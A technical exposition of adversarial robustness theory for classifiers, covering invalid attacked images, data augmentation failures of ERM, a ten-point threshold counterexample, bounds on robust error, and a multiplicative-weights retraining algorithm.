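*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested three people and the language model GPT-4 on 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that a leading robust network had misclassified. From their answers, the study judged 727 of the images (28%) to be invalid. The people performed 25% worse on average on the attacked images than on the clean originals, and each did at least 21% worse. The study puts average human accuracy under attack at 90.46%, close to the ceiling that its scaling laws predict for networks.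 The 28% figure does not estimate the share of invalid images among attacked images in general, because the sample included only hard cases that the network had already misclassified and the panel had only three people.

The second piece of evidence is an anecdote from *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), about a lecture at which the audience saw images with L∞ perturbations of at most 8/255 (0.031). Most of the audience took an altered picture of a house for a road, and one of the sea for a mountain, as the attacker intended. They chose from a limited set of classes, which makes such agreement more likely.

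Yang and colleagues found no conflicts in CIFAR-10 at this same radius, but both findings can be correct. An attack can produce an image that looks like a road even if the dataset contains no photograph of a road close to that image. If real photographs of roads can look like that, the distribution contains a conflict that the dataset is too small to reveal. If they cannot, a classifier could in principle still recover the original label, but it would have to classify as a house an image that people see as a road. In that case, U may be too large for the assumption that labels never change.

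### When a robust classifier exists but training does not find it

Training can miss a robust classifier because there is too little data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, construct problems where a perfectly robust classifier exists but takes an enormous amount of data to learn. Each input has d numbers. The first d − 1 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary function φ of them determines the label. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label.

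An ordinary learner can read the label from the sign of the last number without error. An adversary can set that number to zero with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to use φ to compute the label from the signs of the other numbers. Such a classifier exists, because small changes do not alter those signs. But φ is arbitrary, so its values on the combinations in the training set don't help predict its values on the rest. For 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 numbers, and the signs of the other 22 can combine in about 4.2 million ways. The training set covers at most 1.2% of these combinations, and the learner has to guess on the others. On average over all choices of φ, its robust accuracy is below 51%.

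Replacing a weak H with a richer one has a drawback. H is guaranteed to contain the robust classifier for every φ only if it can label the 4.2 million combinations in every possible way, so its VC dimension must be at least 4.2 million.

On real images, Prach and Lampert find that architectures designed for robustness can fit their training data robustly but do much worse on test data, mostly at an L2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14. At that radius, the networks seem to lack training data rather than expressive power. At larger radii, networks fail to fit even the training data robustly. Dai and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes and could not get its robust error on the training images much below 60%, at a radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at a radius of 1, the smallest they compared. Their experiments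 do not show whether the class of networks is too weak or the optimisation procedure misses the good ones.

### When H fits the natural data but not the copies

A class can be rich enough for the original examples and too weak for their altered copies. Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, isolate this case. They assume that some classifier, possibly outside H, is correct on every natural input and all its transformed copies. This excludes conflicts and noisy labels, so any remaining failure comes from H. They distinguish three levels:

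- In the invariantly realisable setting, some classifier in H is correct on all natural inputs and all their copies.
- In the relaxed realisable setting, some classifier in H is correct on all natural inputs, but it may be wrong on copies that never occur naturally.
- In the agnostic setting, there may be no classifier in H that is correct on all natural inputs.

Shao and colleagues' smallest example has four possible inputs, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and a transformation that flips the sign. Only 1 and 2 occur naturally, and both have label 0. If H contains only the rule "always 0", the problem is invariantly realisable. If H contains only "1 for negative inputs, 0 for positive ones", it is correct on the natural data but wrong on both flipped copies, so the problem is realisable only in the relaxed sense. If H contains only the opposite rule, it is wrong on the natural data, so the problem is agnostic.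 In the second case, OPT measured by robust error is 100%, so the problem is robustly unrealisable, although they do not call it agnostic.

The aim here is low ordinary error on natural inputs, and the copies serve only as additional training data. In the invariantly realisable setting, ERM on the augmented dataset helps. Consider 100 upright images, four rotations of each, and a class H that can label all 400 images in any way. The sample size that guarantees a given accuracy is roughly proportional to 400 for ERM on the original data and to 100 for ERM on the augmented data, because the label of one rotation determines the labels of the other three. Augmentation is still not always the best method. For some classes, any learner that must output a member of H, such as ERM, needs far more examples than a learner that may output a classifier outside H.

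Augmentation can do harm in the relaxed setting. Shao and colleagues describe photographs of land birds in front of land and water birds in front of water, with a transformation that swaps the background. H contains two rules. One labels every bird in front of water a water bird and every other bird a land bird, and the other does the reverse. ERM on the original photographs finds the correct rule from a single example and never errs on natural images. In the augmented dataset, each bird appears once in front of each background, so each rule is right on exactly half of the copies. The two rules have equal error no matter how many photographs the learner collects, and ERM may return the one that is wrong on every natural image.

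Augmentation gains the learner no robustness, because an adversary who can swap backgrounds defeats both rules on every photograph, so both have a robust error of 100%. Here augmentation can reduce only ordinary accuracy, whereas in the counterexample of Ahmadi and colleagues it increases robust error.

The tie arises because the learner cannot tell originals from copies. Giving the originals slightly more weight would break it in favour of the correct rule. Shao and colleagues prove more generally that the number of examples needed by a learner that receives only the mixed dataset can exceed the VC dimension of H by any factor. Learners that distinguish originals from copies avoid this, and the paper gives two that need close to the smallest possible number of examples. Most of its results on augmentation require the transformations to form a group, so that another transformation in the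 set can undo each one. Swapping a background satisfies this condition, but masking does not, because no second mask restores the hidden pixels.

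## How training on perturbed copies picks the wrong classifier

Ahmadi and colleagues need only a few points on a line to make ERM on the augmented dataset fail when OPT is above zero.

### Ten examples on a line

Their construction works for any n, with n positive examples, n negative examples, and n perturbed copies of each example. With n = 5, there are ten examples and 50 copies. H again consists of thresholds.

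| Examples | Label | Original at | Five copies at |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3, P4 | positive | 1 | one at 0, four at 0.75 |
| P5 | positive | 1 | all at 0.75 |
| N1, N2, N3, N4 | negative | −1 | all at −0.75 |
| N5 | negative | −1 | all at 0 |

The difficulty is at 0, where there are nine copies. Five are negative, all from N5, and four are positive, each from a different example. A threshold gives all nine the same label, so it misclassifies either the five or the four. The next table lists every kind of threshold.

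| Threshold t | Wrong originals | Wrong copies | Failed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| at or below −1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| above −1, up to −0.75 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| above −0.75, up to 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| above 0, up to 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| above 0.75, up to 1 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| above 1 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

ERM returns a threshold between 0 and 0.75, because such a threshold makes four errors, the minimum. The adversary can then present the copy at 0 for each of P1 to P4, so the robust error is 40%. A threshold just below 0 makes five errors, all on N5, and its robust error is 10%. N5 and P1 share the point 0, so no classifier of any kind can do better, and OPT is 10%.

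Ahmadi and colleagues attribute the failure to ERM counting all mistakes equally. Once a classifier gets one copy of N5 wrong, the adversary can already win on N5 and gains nothing from errors on the other four copies, but ERM counts each of those errors too.

For general n, ERM returns a threshold with robust error (n − 1)/2n, although another threshold has robust error 1/2n. When n = 100, the augmented dataset has 20,200 points, of which ERM's threshold gets 99 wrong and the better threshold gets 100 wrong. Their augmented errors are almost the same, 0.490% and 0.495%, but their robust errors are 49.5% and 0.5%. A rule that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 50%, only 0.5 percentage points worse than ERM's threshold. OPT shrinks towards zero as n grows, so this failure can occur even when a problem is very close to robustly realisable, the case in which a single ERM run is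 enough.

More data makes the failure more certain. Suppose the learner draws each example uniformly at random from the ten. A sample of ten misses N5 about 35% of the time, and by luck ERM then almost always returns a threshold below 0. In a large sample, N5 makes up about a tenth of the examples and P1 to P4 together about four tenths. The negative copies at 0 outnumber the positive ones by about five to four, so ERM almost surely returns the worse threshold.

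ERM fails in the example because it minimises the wrong quantity, not because the robust problem takes too many examples to learn. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, whatever the perturbation sets are, the best learner for robust error needs at most a constant factor more examples than the best learner for ordinary error. This holds whether or not OPT is zero.

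### A bound on the damage

The failure cannot be arbitrarily bad for a given number of copies. For a classifier h, let R(h) be the number of training examples on which it fails and A(h) the number of copies it gets wrong, counting only versions in U(x). Every failed example has at least one wrong copy and at most k, so

$$R(h)\le A(h)\le k\,R(h).$$

Let ĥ be the classifier that ERM returns and h* a classifier in H with the fewest failed examples. ERM minimises A, so A(ĥ) is at most A(h*), and therefore

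$$R(\hat h)\le A(\hat h)\le A(h^*)\le k\,R(h^*).$$

On the training set, ERM's robust error is at most k times OPT. In the example of Ahmadi and colleagues, k is 5 and ERM's robust error is 4 times OPT. In general, their construction gives a ratio of k − 1. The ratio can reach k if P5 also has one of its copies at 0. There are then five positive and five negative copies at 0, so ERM may return a threshold on either side. A threshold above 0 fails on all five positive examples, five times as many as the best threshold does.

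With masks, the original image is in the augmented dataset but not in U(x), so a failed example can contribute k + 1 errors instead of k. The constant in the bound then becomes k + 1, provided h* misclassifies an original only when it also misclassifies one of that image's copies. If training stops short of the minimum and the learner's classifier makes s more errors on the copies than the best possible, the bound on the number of failed examples rises by s.

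The same argument applies to the whole distribution if every input has k copies. The probability of misclassifying a random copy is at least 1/k of the robust error and at most the robust error, so a classifier that minimises this probability has at most k times the lowest possible robust error.

This guarantee is useful when k is small. If each image has four rotations and OPT is 2%, ERM's robust error on the training set is at most 8%. But with PatchCleanser's 666 masked copies, the bound is useless when OPT is above 0.15%, because it exceeds 100%.

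### Depth of failure

The factor k is a worst case, and the actual damage depends on how errors cluster. Define the depth of a classifier's failures as the average number of wrong copies per failed example, d(h) = A(h)/R(h). It lies between 1 and k. Substituting A = dR for both classifiers gives

$$\frac{R(\hat h)}{R(h^*)}=\frac{A(\hat h)}{A(h^*)}\cdot\frac{d(h^*)}{d(\hat h)}\le\frac{d(h^*)}{d(\hat h)}.$$

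So ERM's choice can have a much higher robust error than the best classifier only if the best classifier misclassifies many copies of a few examples, while ERM's choice misclassifies a few copies of many examples. In the ten-example case, the best classifier has a depth of 5 and ERM's choice has a depth of 1. ERM's choice misclassifies four fifths as many copies, so its robust error is 4/5 × 5 = 4 times as high. For the three employees in the opening section, the thresholds of 40 and 42 hours have depths of 1 and 2, which accounts for the factor of two between their robust errors.

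The harm is small in two situations. The first is when the best classifier's failures are shallow. For example, if it gets an average of 1.5 copies wrong per failed example, ERM fails on at most 1.5 times as many examples, because ERM's own average cannot be below 1. The second is when ERM's failures are deep. ERM then fails on at most k/d(ĥ) times as many examples as the best classifier, and this bound is close to 1 when ERM gets nearly every copy of a failed example wrong.

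A learner can check for deep failures without knowing h*. The chain of inequalities above gives R(h*) ≥ A(ĥ)/k, so the number of copies that an exact ERM run gets wrong, divided by k, is a lower bound on OPT. Suppose k is 666 and ERM's classifier, trained on 1,000 images, gets 60,000 masked copies wrong, all from 300 of the images. The depth is then 200. Every classifier in H must fail on at least 60,000/666 images, which rounds up to 91, so ERM's 300 failures are at most 3.3 times the minimum. In the ten-example case, the bound is 4/5, which rounds up to 1, the number of examples on which the best threshold fails.

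A failure can be deep because one mask hides the decisive part of the image. If the classifier then errs whatever the other mask does, it fails on all 36 pairs that include this mask. If all of ERM's failures are of this kind, the ratio is at most 666/36, or 18.5. When a small object is at the centre of a 224-pixel image, four of PatchCleanser's overlapping masks may each hide it. Of the 666 pairs, 138 include at least one of these four, so the ratio would fall to at most 4.8. But a failure that needs one particular pair of masks can still have a depth of 1, and many such failures would make ERM's choice poor.

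Olivier and Raj (2022) estimate a related quantity for neural networks in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* They start with a hypothetical defence that removes 99% of the dangerous perturbations around every input. Its worst-case accuracy is still zero, the same as with no defence. In the terms used here, A has fallen by a factor of 100 and R has not changed. Olivier and Raj argue that such a defence may still be useful, for instance where attackers find perturbations harder to craft than researchers do, or in combination with another partial defence.

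An image has too many perturbations to count one by one, so adversarial sparsity measures how much freedom an attacker needs. For attacks that move every pixel value up or down by a fixed amount, a pattern of ups and downs and an order of the pixels are drawn at random. Adversarial sparsity is the number of pixels, taken in that order, that the attacker must be free to change before an attack succeeds, averaged over many draws. A higher value suggests fewer successful perturbations. If successful perturbations are scattered at random, sparsity falls by roughly one pixel each time their number doubles.

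On CIFAR-10, Olivier and Raj found that many improvements on robustness benchmarks came from removing a few leftover perturbations around inputs that were already almost robust. These were shallow failures, where a small reduction in A greatly reduces R. They also found that ordinary data augmentation, without adversarial training, increased sparsity but not enough to measurably improve worst-case accuracy. One would expect this if augmentation mainly makes failures shallower.

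Sparsity is only an indirect guide to depth, because it also depends on how the successful perturbations are arranged. If the attack succeeds exactly when one corner pixel goes up, half of all perturbations succeed, so half of the random patterns need no change. For the others, the attacker must reach that pixel, which may come late in the order. The average can therefore be high even though the failure is very deep.

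### The failure without a shared point

ERM's failure in the ten-example case does not depend on the conflict at the point 0, which N5 shares with four positive examples and which no classifier could resolve. If we move the five copies of N5 to 0.1 and the four difficult positive copies to −0.1, and leave everything else in place, no two examples with different labels share a version, so the conflict graph has no edges.

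| Threshold t | Wrong copies | Failed examples |
|---|---|---|
| above −0.75, up to −0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| above −0.1, up to 0.1 | 9 | 5 |
| above 0.1, up to 0.75 | 4 | 4 |

The remaining thresholds still get 25 copies wrong. ERM again makes four errors and fails on four examples when it could have failed on one. This time the cause is that H is too weak, because a threshold cannot label −0.1 positive and 0.1 negative. A class whose classifiers can switch labels three times along the line contains a perfect classifier, which is negative below −0.5, positive from −0.5 to 0, negative from 0 to 0.5 and positive above 0.5. With that class, a single ERM run achieves zero robust error on the training set. If the points move the other way, with N5's copies at −0.1 and the positive ones at 0.1, a threshold of 0 gets everything right and ERM finds it without a larger H.

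This variant also shows why the lower bound from ERM's errors is useful. *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021) uses the largest matching in the conflict graph to compute an upper bound on any model's accuracy under attack. Here the matching is empty, so that bound does not rule out a perfect classifier, and one does exist outside H. But dividing ERM's four errors by k = 5 and rounding up shows that every threshold fails on at least one example.

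Separating the points also removes the objection that the result depends on how the learner counts repeated points. In the original construction, all five copies of N5 are at the same place, so they could count as five data points or one. If repeats within an example count once, there is one negative copy at 0 against four positive ones, and ERM returns the better threshold. Montasser and colleagues define the augmented dataset as a set of labelled points, which also merges repeats from different examples. There would then be one negative and one positive point at 0, which is a tie.

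But N5's copies can instead be at 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.14, with the four positive copies at −0.10, −0.11, −0.12 and −0.13. These nine points then include no repeats to remove. The other copies and the originals can be spread out slightly in the same way. The best threshold on the augmented data still lies between 0.14 and the positive copies near 0.75. It makes four errors on that data and still fails on four examples.

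### Equal weight for every example

Giving every example the same total weight, so that each copy of x counts 1/|U(x)|, does not fix the problem. In the ten-example case, this divides every count by five, so a threshold above 0 has a weighted error of 4/5 and one below 0 has a weighted error of 1. ERM still picks a threshold above 0, and the factor-k bound does not improve either.

Giving each example equal total weight does correct for differences in the number of copies. Suppose P1 to P4 each had only one copy, at 0, while N5 still had five copies there. Without weights, ERM would choose the negative label at 0 by five to four. With weights, N5 would count as 1 and the positive examples as 4 in total, so ERM would correctly choose the positive label.

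When every example has k copies, the problem is how each example's weight is divided among its copies. P1 has four easy copies at 0.75, which carry four fifths of its weight although the adversary will never use them. If P1 to P4 each had all their weight on their copy at 0, a threshold above 0 would have a weighted error of 4 and ERM would reject it. Choosing such weights requires knowing which copies are difficult, and this depends on the classifier. The next section describes a way to find these weights by retraining repeatedly and changing them after each round.

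### A dataset that does not record which copies belong together

Any method that receives only the list of labelled points, without their grouping into examples, faces the same limit as ERM. This can be shown by regrouping the 50 copies without moving or relabelling any of them:

- Each of the five negative examples now has one copy at 0 and four at −0.75.
- One positive example has four copies at 0 and one at 0.75.
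- The other four positive examples have all their copies at 0.75.

There are still 20 negative copies at −0.75, five negative and four positive copies at 0, and 21 positive copies at 0.75. The originals have not moved either, so the augmented dataset is identical. But a threshold above 0 now fails on only one example, while a threshold below 0 fails on five. ERM still returns a threshold above 0, which is now the best choice.

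A deterministic learner that sees only the list must return the same classifier for both groupings. If it labels 0 negative, it fails on at least four examples in the original grouping, where the best classifier fails on one. If it labels 0 positive, it fails on at least five in the other grouping, where the best classifier again fails on one. This is true however the learner analyzes the list, even if it can return classifiers outside H. In general, the learner fails on at least n − 1 times as many examples as the best classifier in one of the two groupings.

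In the setting of Shao and colleagues, telling originals from copies was enough for good ordinary accuracy, but it is not enough for robust error. Both groupings above have the same originals at the same positions, so the learner also needs to know which original each copy came from. Practical systems normally have this information because they generate the copies themselves, but they lose it when they pass the copies to an ordinary training procedure as separate data points.

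### Classifiers with no restriction

Enlarging H fixes the variant with separated points but not the original example. With no restriction on the classifier, ERM can choose the label at each point independently, so it gives each point the label that most of the copies there have. At 0, five copies are negative and four are positive, so ERM labels 0 negative and P1 to P4 still fail.

The robust optimum depends on the smallest vertex cover of the whole conflict graph. In the ten-example case, that cover is N5 alone. A local majority can differ widely from the robust optimum even when no example has repeated copies.

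Suppose the manager can report any total from 31 to 40 hours for either of two undeserving employees, X and Y. Ten other employees deserve a bonus. For each of them, the manager can report any of nine totals above 40 or one total from 31 to 40, which is different for each employee. Every employee therefore has ten possible reports.

At each total from 31 to 40, two copies are labelled "no", from X and Y, and one is labelled "yes", so ERM answers "no". It gets ten copies wrong, and all ten deserving employees can lose their bonus. Answering "yes" at all ten totals gets 20 copies wrong, but only X and Y can gain a bonus they don't deserve. The robust error is 10/12 for ERM and 2/12 for answering "yes", and the depths are 1 and 10. The robust errors differ by a factor of 5 rather than 10 because ERM gets half as many copies wrong.

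The local rule goes wrong because how much a mistake counts at one total depends on the classifier's decisions at the others. Once the classifier has wrongly given X a bonus at 31 hours, further mistakes on X add nothing to its error. But a majority taken at 32 hours alone still counts X's copy in full.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, draw a similar distinction between two optimal classifiers for a distribution. The Bayes optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label, which makes it the most accurate on unaltered inputs. The r-optimal classifier maximises the probability that a prediction is correct and stays the same under changes to the input smaller than r. With unlimited data, an unrestricted ERM learner trained on perturbed copies approaches the Bayes optimal classifier for the distribution of copies, and that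 classifier can be far from the r-optimal classifier for the distribution of examples.

One way to approximate the r-optimal classifier is to delete the fewest training examples that leave the classes at least 2r apart, and then train on the rest. Two examples conflict if they have different labels and are less than 2r apart, so the deleted examples form a smallest vertex cover of the graph that links conflicting examples. With two labels, this set can be found in time proportional to the number of conflicts times the square root of the number of examples. With three or more, a greedy method deletes at most twice as many examples as necessary. In experiments with nearest-neighbour classifiers, decision trees and random forests, this deletion consistently improved robustness, and on several datasets it did better than retraining with adversarial examples added to the data. These classifiers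 resemble the local majority rule because they base each prediction on nearby training points, but the experiments do not show that this resemblance is why deletion helped.

### An adversary who must choose one transformation for all inputs

So far the adversary has chosen its perturbation after seeing each input, but some attacks have to be prepared in advance. Montasser, Shao and Abbe mention adversarial patches, attack prompts for language models and "universal" perturbations applied to every image. They measure a classifier's error as its largest error under any single transformation in 𝒯, which suits such attacks. They point out that a single ERM run on all transformed copies minimises the average error over transformations, whereas the aim is to minimise the maximum.

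Suppose we apply ten transformations to each of 100 images, which gives 1,000 copies. Classifier F is wrong on 50 images under one transformation and never wrong under the other nine, so its average error is 5%. Classifier G is wrong on six images under each transformation, so its average error is 6%. ERM selects F, although an adversary who applies the same transformation to every image can cause a 50% error rate for F and only 6% for G.

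How the two compare against an adversary who sees each image depends on whether G's errors fall on the same images:

| Classifier | Wrong copies | Error under worst fixed transformation | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| G, same six images each time | 60 | 6% | 6% |
| G, six different images each time | 60 | 6% | 60% |

If the errors fall on different images, ERM's choice of F is correct against an adversary who sees each image before choosing a perturbation, but wrong against one who must choose the perturbation beforehand.

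A classifier's errors can be shown in a grid with a row for each image, a column for each transformation and a mark for each error. ERM minimizes the total number of marks, robust error depends on the number of rows that contain a mark, and the fixed adversary uses the column with the most marks. In the ten-example case, ERM chose a classifier whose marks were spread over many rows, which is bad for robust error. Here it chooses one whose marks are concentrated in a single column. Only the total affects ERM's choice, not whether the errors are spread out or concentrated.

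The bound has the same form as before. The fullest column has at most as many marks as the whole grid, and the whole grid has at most |𝒯| times as many marks as that column. ERM's error under the worst transformation is therefore at most |𝒯| times the lowest achievable. With ten transformations, this factor is 10, and F's error under the worst transformation is about 8.3 times G's.

Enlarging the list of transformations puts the two adversaries in a single framework. Feige and colleagues note that an adversary who chooses after seeing the input is equivalent to one who chooses in advance among all rules that assign a version to every input. For ten examples with five copies each, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, such rules. Each copy appears in a fifth of them, so a classifier's average error over all the rules equals the fraction of the 50 copies it gets wrong. The threshold above 0 has an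 average error of 8%, but its error ranges from zero to 40% depending on the rule. The threshold below 0 has an error of 10% under every rule, because it misclassifies all five copies of N5.

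## Retraining with changing weights on the perturbations

ERM makes the right choice in the ten-example case once the copies of P1 to P4 at 0 have enough weight. Feige and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such weights by training a classifier, raising the weight of every copy it gets wrong, and training again with the new weights. After many rounds, the algorithm combines all the classifiers. Each training run is an ordinary ERM call, except that a mistake on a copy adds that copy's weight to the training error.

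### A game between learner and adversary

The algorithm treats robust learning as a zero-sum game. For each training example x, the adversary chooses a probability distribution over the versions in U(x). The learner chooses a probability distribution Q over H and draws its classifier from Q. The adversary gains, and the learner loses, the expected fraction of examples that the learner gets wrong.

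By the minimax theorem, the lowest error the learner can guarantee equals the highest error the adversary can force. This common number is the value of the game:

$$V=\min_{Q}\max_{P_1,\dots,P_m}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_i,\,h\sim Q}\,\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y_i]=\max_{P_1,\dots,P_m}\min_{Q}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_i,\,h\sim Q}\,\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y_i].$$

In the ten-example case, the adversary always presents N5 at 0. If it also presents each of P1 to P4 at 0 with probability 1/4, labelling 0 negative causes one expected error. Labelling 0 positive also causes one error, on N5, so the value of the game is 1/10, the same as OPT. An adversary who picks copies uniformly at random presents each of P1 to P4 at 0 with probability only 1/5, so labelling 0 negative causes 0.8 expected errors instead of 1. Plain ERM on the copies is the best reply to this uniform adversary,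 which is why it chooses the wrong threshold.

If the adversary's probabilities are fixed, the learner's best reply is the classifier with the lowest weighted error, and an ERM oracle can find it. The adversary's side follows the multiplicative weights rule, which raises the weight of every misclassified copy by a fixed factor 1 + η:

```
Input: examples (x_1, y_1), ..., (x_m, y_m); a number η > 0; a number of rounds T

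set w(i, z) = 1 for every example i and every z in U(x_i)
for t = 1, ..., T:
    for every i and z:
        P(i, z) = w(i, z) / (sum of w(i, z') over all z' in U(x_i))
    h_t = the classifier h in H with the smallest total of P(i, z)
          over all pairs (i, z) with h(z) ≠ y_i
    for every i and z with h_t(z) ≠ y_i:
        w(i, z) = (1 + η) × w(i, z)
return the majority vote of h_1, ..., h_T
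```

The division in the fifth line is essential because it makes the weights of each example's copies add up to 1 in every round, so no example can count for more than one error.

### Three rounds on the ten examples

With η = 0.5, the algorithm corrects ERM's mistake after one round. The table gives the total weight of the copies that each of the two competitive thresholds misclassifies.

| Round | Weight of each positive copy at 0 | Threshold above 0 | Threshold below 0 | ERM returns |
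|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 | above 0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.00 | below 0 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 1.00 | below 0 |

The first round is plain ERM, and it fails on P1 to P4. Each of these examples has one wrong copy, whose weight rises from 1 to 1.5 while the other four copies stay at 1. Dividing by the new total of 5.5 gives each wrong copy a weight of about 0.27. The four wrong copies together now weigh 1.09, more than N5, so ERM switches to a threshold below 0.

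That threshold misclassifies all five copies of N5. Their weights all rise by the same factor, so the division cancels the change and N5 still counts for 1. Round 3 and every later round therefore repeat round 2. Two of the first three classifiers label 0 as positive, so the majority vote of all three has a robust error of 10%, the best possible.

A smaller η delays the switch, which happens once the weight of each positive copy at 0 exceeds 1/4. With η = 0.1, ERM makes the same mistake four times before it switches, and the vote becomes correct after nine rounds.

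The listing in Ahmadi and colleagues has an index error, which Montasser repeats. It computes the probabilities for the next round from the weights before the update. If we followed it as printed, the adversary would be one round behind, ERM would return the wrong threshold in rounds 1 and 2, and a vote over three rounds would still fail on four examples. The definition in the original paper uses the updated weights, as above.

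The algorithm also works on the case of X and Y from the previous section, where an unrestricted learner took the local majority at each total. At each of the ten contested totals, the copies of X and Y labelled "no" have a combined weight of 0.2, and the one copy labelled "yes" has a weight of 0.1. With η = 0.5, two mistakes raise the weight of the "yes" copy to exactly 0.2, and a third raises it to 0.27. Even if ERM breaks the tie in round 3 in favour of "no", it predicts "yes" at all ten totals from round 4 on. A vote over seven rounds then fails only on X and Y, so the robust error is 2/12 instead of 10/12.

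### Why the weights lead to low robust error

The proof tracks the total weight of one example's copies. Let F_t be the share of this weight on copies that the classifier of round t gets wrong. The total starts at k, if the example has k copies, and grows by a factor of 1 + ηF_t in round t. Suppose that over T rounds the classifiers get one particular copy wrong L times. That copy ends with weight (1 + η)^L, which cannot exceed the total:

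$$(1+\eta)^{L}\le k\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\eta F_t).$$

Taking logarithms and using η − η² ≤ ln(1 + η) ≤ η gives

$$\frac{L}{T}\le\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}F_t+\eta+\frac{\ln k}{\eta T}.$$

Setting η = √(ln k / T) makes the last two terms sum to 2√(ln k / T). So the classifiers can't get any single copy wrong much more often than the weighted average F_t. If they did, that copy would gain weight until it dominated the average.

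It remains to bound the weighted average over all examples. Take the classifier h* with the lowest robust error on the training set. However many copies of a failed example h* gets wrong, their weights add up to at most 1, so its weighted error is at most OPT in every round. ERM returns a classifier that does at least as well under the current weights. With OPT measured on the training set, it follows that

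$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\max_{z\in U(x_i)}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbf 1[h_t(z)\neq y_i]\ \le\ \mathrm{OPT}+2\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

The same argument shows that, in every round, OPT is at least ERM's weighted error divided by the number of examples. In the ten-example case, this lower bound is 8% in the first round and 10% from the second on, so no threshold has a robust error below 10%. The first round's bound is the one from the previous section, the number of copies ERM gets wrong divided by k. Later rounds can raise this bound, but never above the value of the game, which may be lower than OPT.

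### From a random classifier to a majority vote

The left side of the inequality above describes a learner who draws one of the T classifiers at random after the adversary has chosen its copy. Feige and colleagues prove that this learner's expected error is at most OPT + ε if T is large enough.

The adversary's success can depend on whether it chooses a copy before or after the learner draws a classifier. Suppose there is one example with three copies, and H contains three classifiers, each wrong on a different copy, so each has a robust error of 100%. The learner draws one of the three uniformly at random. If the adversary must choose a copy before the draw, it succeeds only a third of the time. If it sees the drawn classifier first, it always succeeds. A majority vote of the three is right on every copy, so it has zero robust error although OPT is 100%. This is possible because the vote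 need not belong to H.

PatchCleanser cannot use a random draw, because its certificate requires one fixed classifier to be right on all the masked copies of an image. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore analyse the majority vote, which is wrong on a copy only if at least half the classifiers are wrong on it. If the random draw has an expected error of 5%, at most 10% of examples can have a copy that at least half the classifiers get wrong, since a larger share would push the average above 5%. The robust error of the vote is therefore at most twice the left side of the inequality, and the guarantee becomes 2 OPT + ε.

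A majority vote can have a higher robust error than each of its members. Suppose three classifiers face ten examples, and each fails on a different pair of the same three examples. Each classifier has a robust error of 20%, but two of them fail on each of the three examples, so the vote has a robust error of 30%. If 99 classifiers each fail on 50 of the same 99 examples, arranged so that 50 classifiers fail on each example, the vote's robust error is 1.98 times that of each classifier. If H contains only these classifiers and every example has one distinct version, the classifiers always tie under the weights. An oracle that breaks ties unluckily may return each in turn, so the factor 2 is not merely an artefact of the proof.

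None of this is a concern for thresholds. The majority vote of an odd number of thresholds is their median, so the learner's output stays in H.

A bound of 2 OPT + ε remains informative until OPT approaches 50%, whereas the factor-k bound for PatchCleanser's masks was useless once OPT exceeded 0.15%. Ahmadi and colleagues note that the new bound for the masks also holds for the patches. When k is 2, however, the vote's guarantee is no better than the factor of 2 that plain ERM already has on the training set.

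### How many rounds and examples it takes

Ahmadi and colleagues set the number of rounds at

$$T=\frac{32\ln k}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.1 and k = 100, this is about 14,700 ERM calls. The count depends only weakly on the number of perturbations, so using 666 copies per example raises it to about 20,800. Halving ε quadruples the count. With this T, the excess term 2√(ln k / T) is about 0.35ε. The vote doubles this term to 0.71ε, which leaves 0.29ε for the difference between the training set and new inputs.

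The bound is loose in easy cases. For the ten examples, k is 5, and ε = 0.1 requires about 5,150 rounds with η ≈ 0.018. At that η, ERM returns the wrong threshold in the first 17 rounds and the right one in every later round, so the vote is optimal after 35 rounds.

The original analysis required the number of rounds to grow in proportion to the number of training examples, and it covered only finite hypothesis classes. The later one removes the first requirement by measuring the average error per example, and it replaces the size of H with its VC dimension. If r stands for ln k/ε², the number of examples it asks for is of order

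$$\mathrm{VC}(H)\,r^2\ln r+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the product of three factors. The first is the VC dimension of the class of votes over T = 32r classifiers from H, which can be up to order VC(H) · T ln T. The second is about ln k, because robust error depends on the labels of all mk copies of the m examples, which raises the relevant dimension. The third is 1/ε², which is needed, as in ordinary learning, for training error to reliably estimate true error to within ε.

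For a class of VC dimension 1 with k = 100 and ε = 0.1, the first term is about 1.3 million, ignoring the unknown constant. If the output were guaranteed to stay in H, the corresponding figure would be ln k/ε², or about 460. The smaller figure applies to thresholds, because a vote over thresholds is again a threshold. Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that methods that assume a RERM oracle need fewer examples, and present the need for extra data as a drawback of relying on ERM alone.

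In 2023, Montasser listed as an open question whether the sample size's dependence on k can be removed when OPT is above zero. The 2026 result on optimal VC rates, described in the previous section, shows that the best learner needs no more examples as k grows, but it does not improve the bound for this algorithm.

The algorithm as written also needs memory to store a weight for every copy, which means about 866 million numbers for ImageNet with 666 masked copies per image. The learner can avoid storing these weights because each one is (1 + η) raised to the number of past classifiers that got the copy wrong. It can recompute a weight when needed, but this requires running every earlier classifier again. For a related algorithm, Montasser and colleagues propose a procedure that draws perturbations in proportion to such weights without listing them. Whether such a procedure is practical depends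 on the perturbations.

### Why boosting needs a perfectly robust classifier

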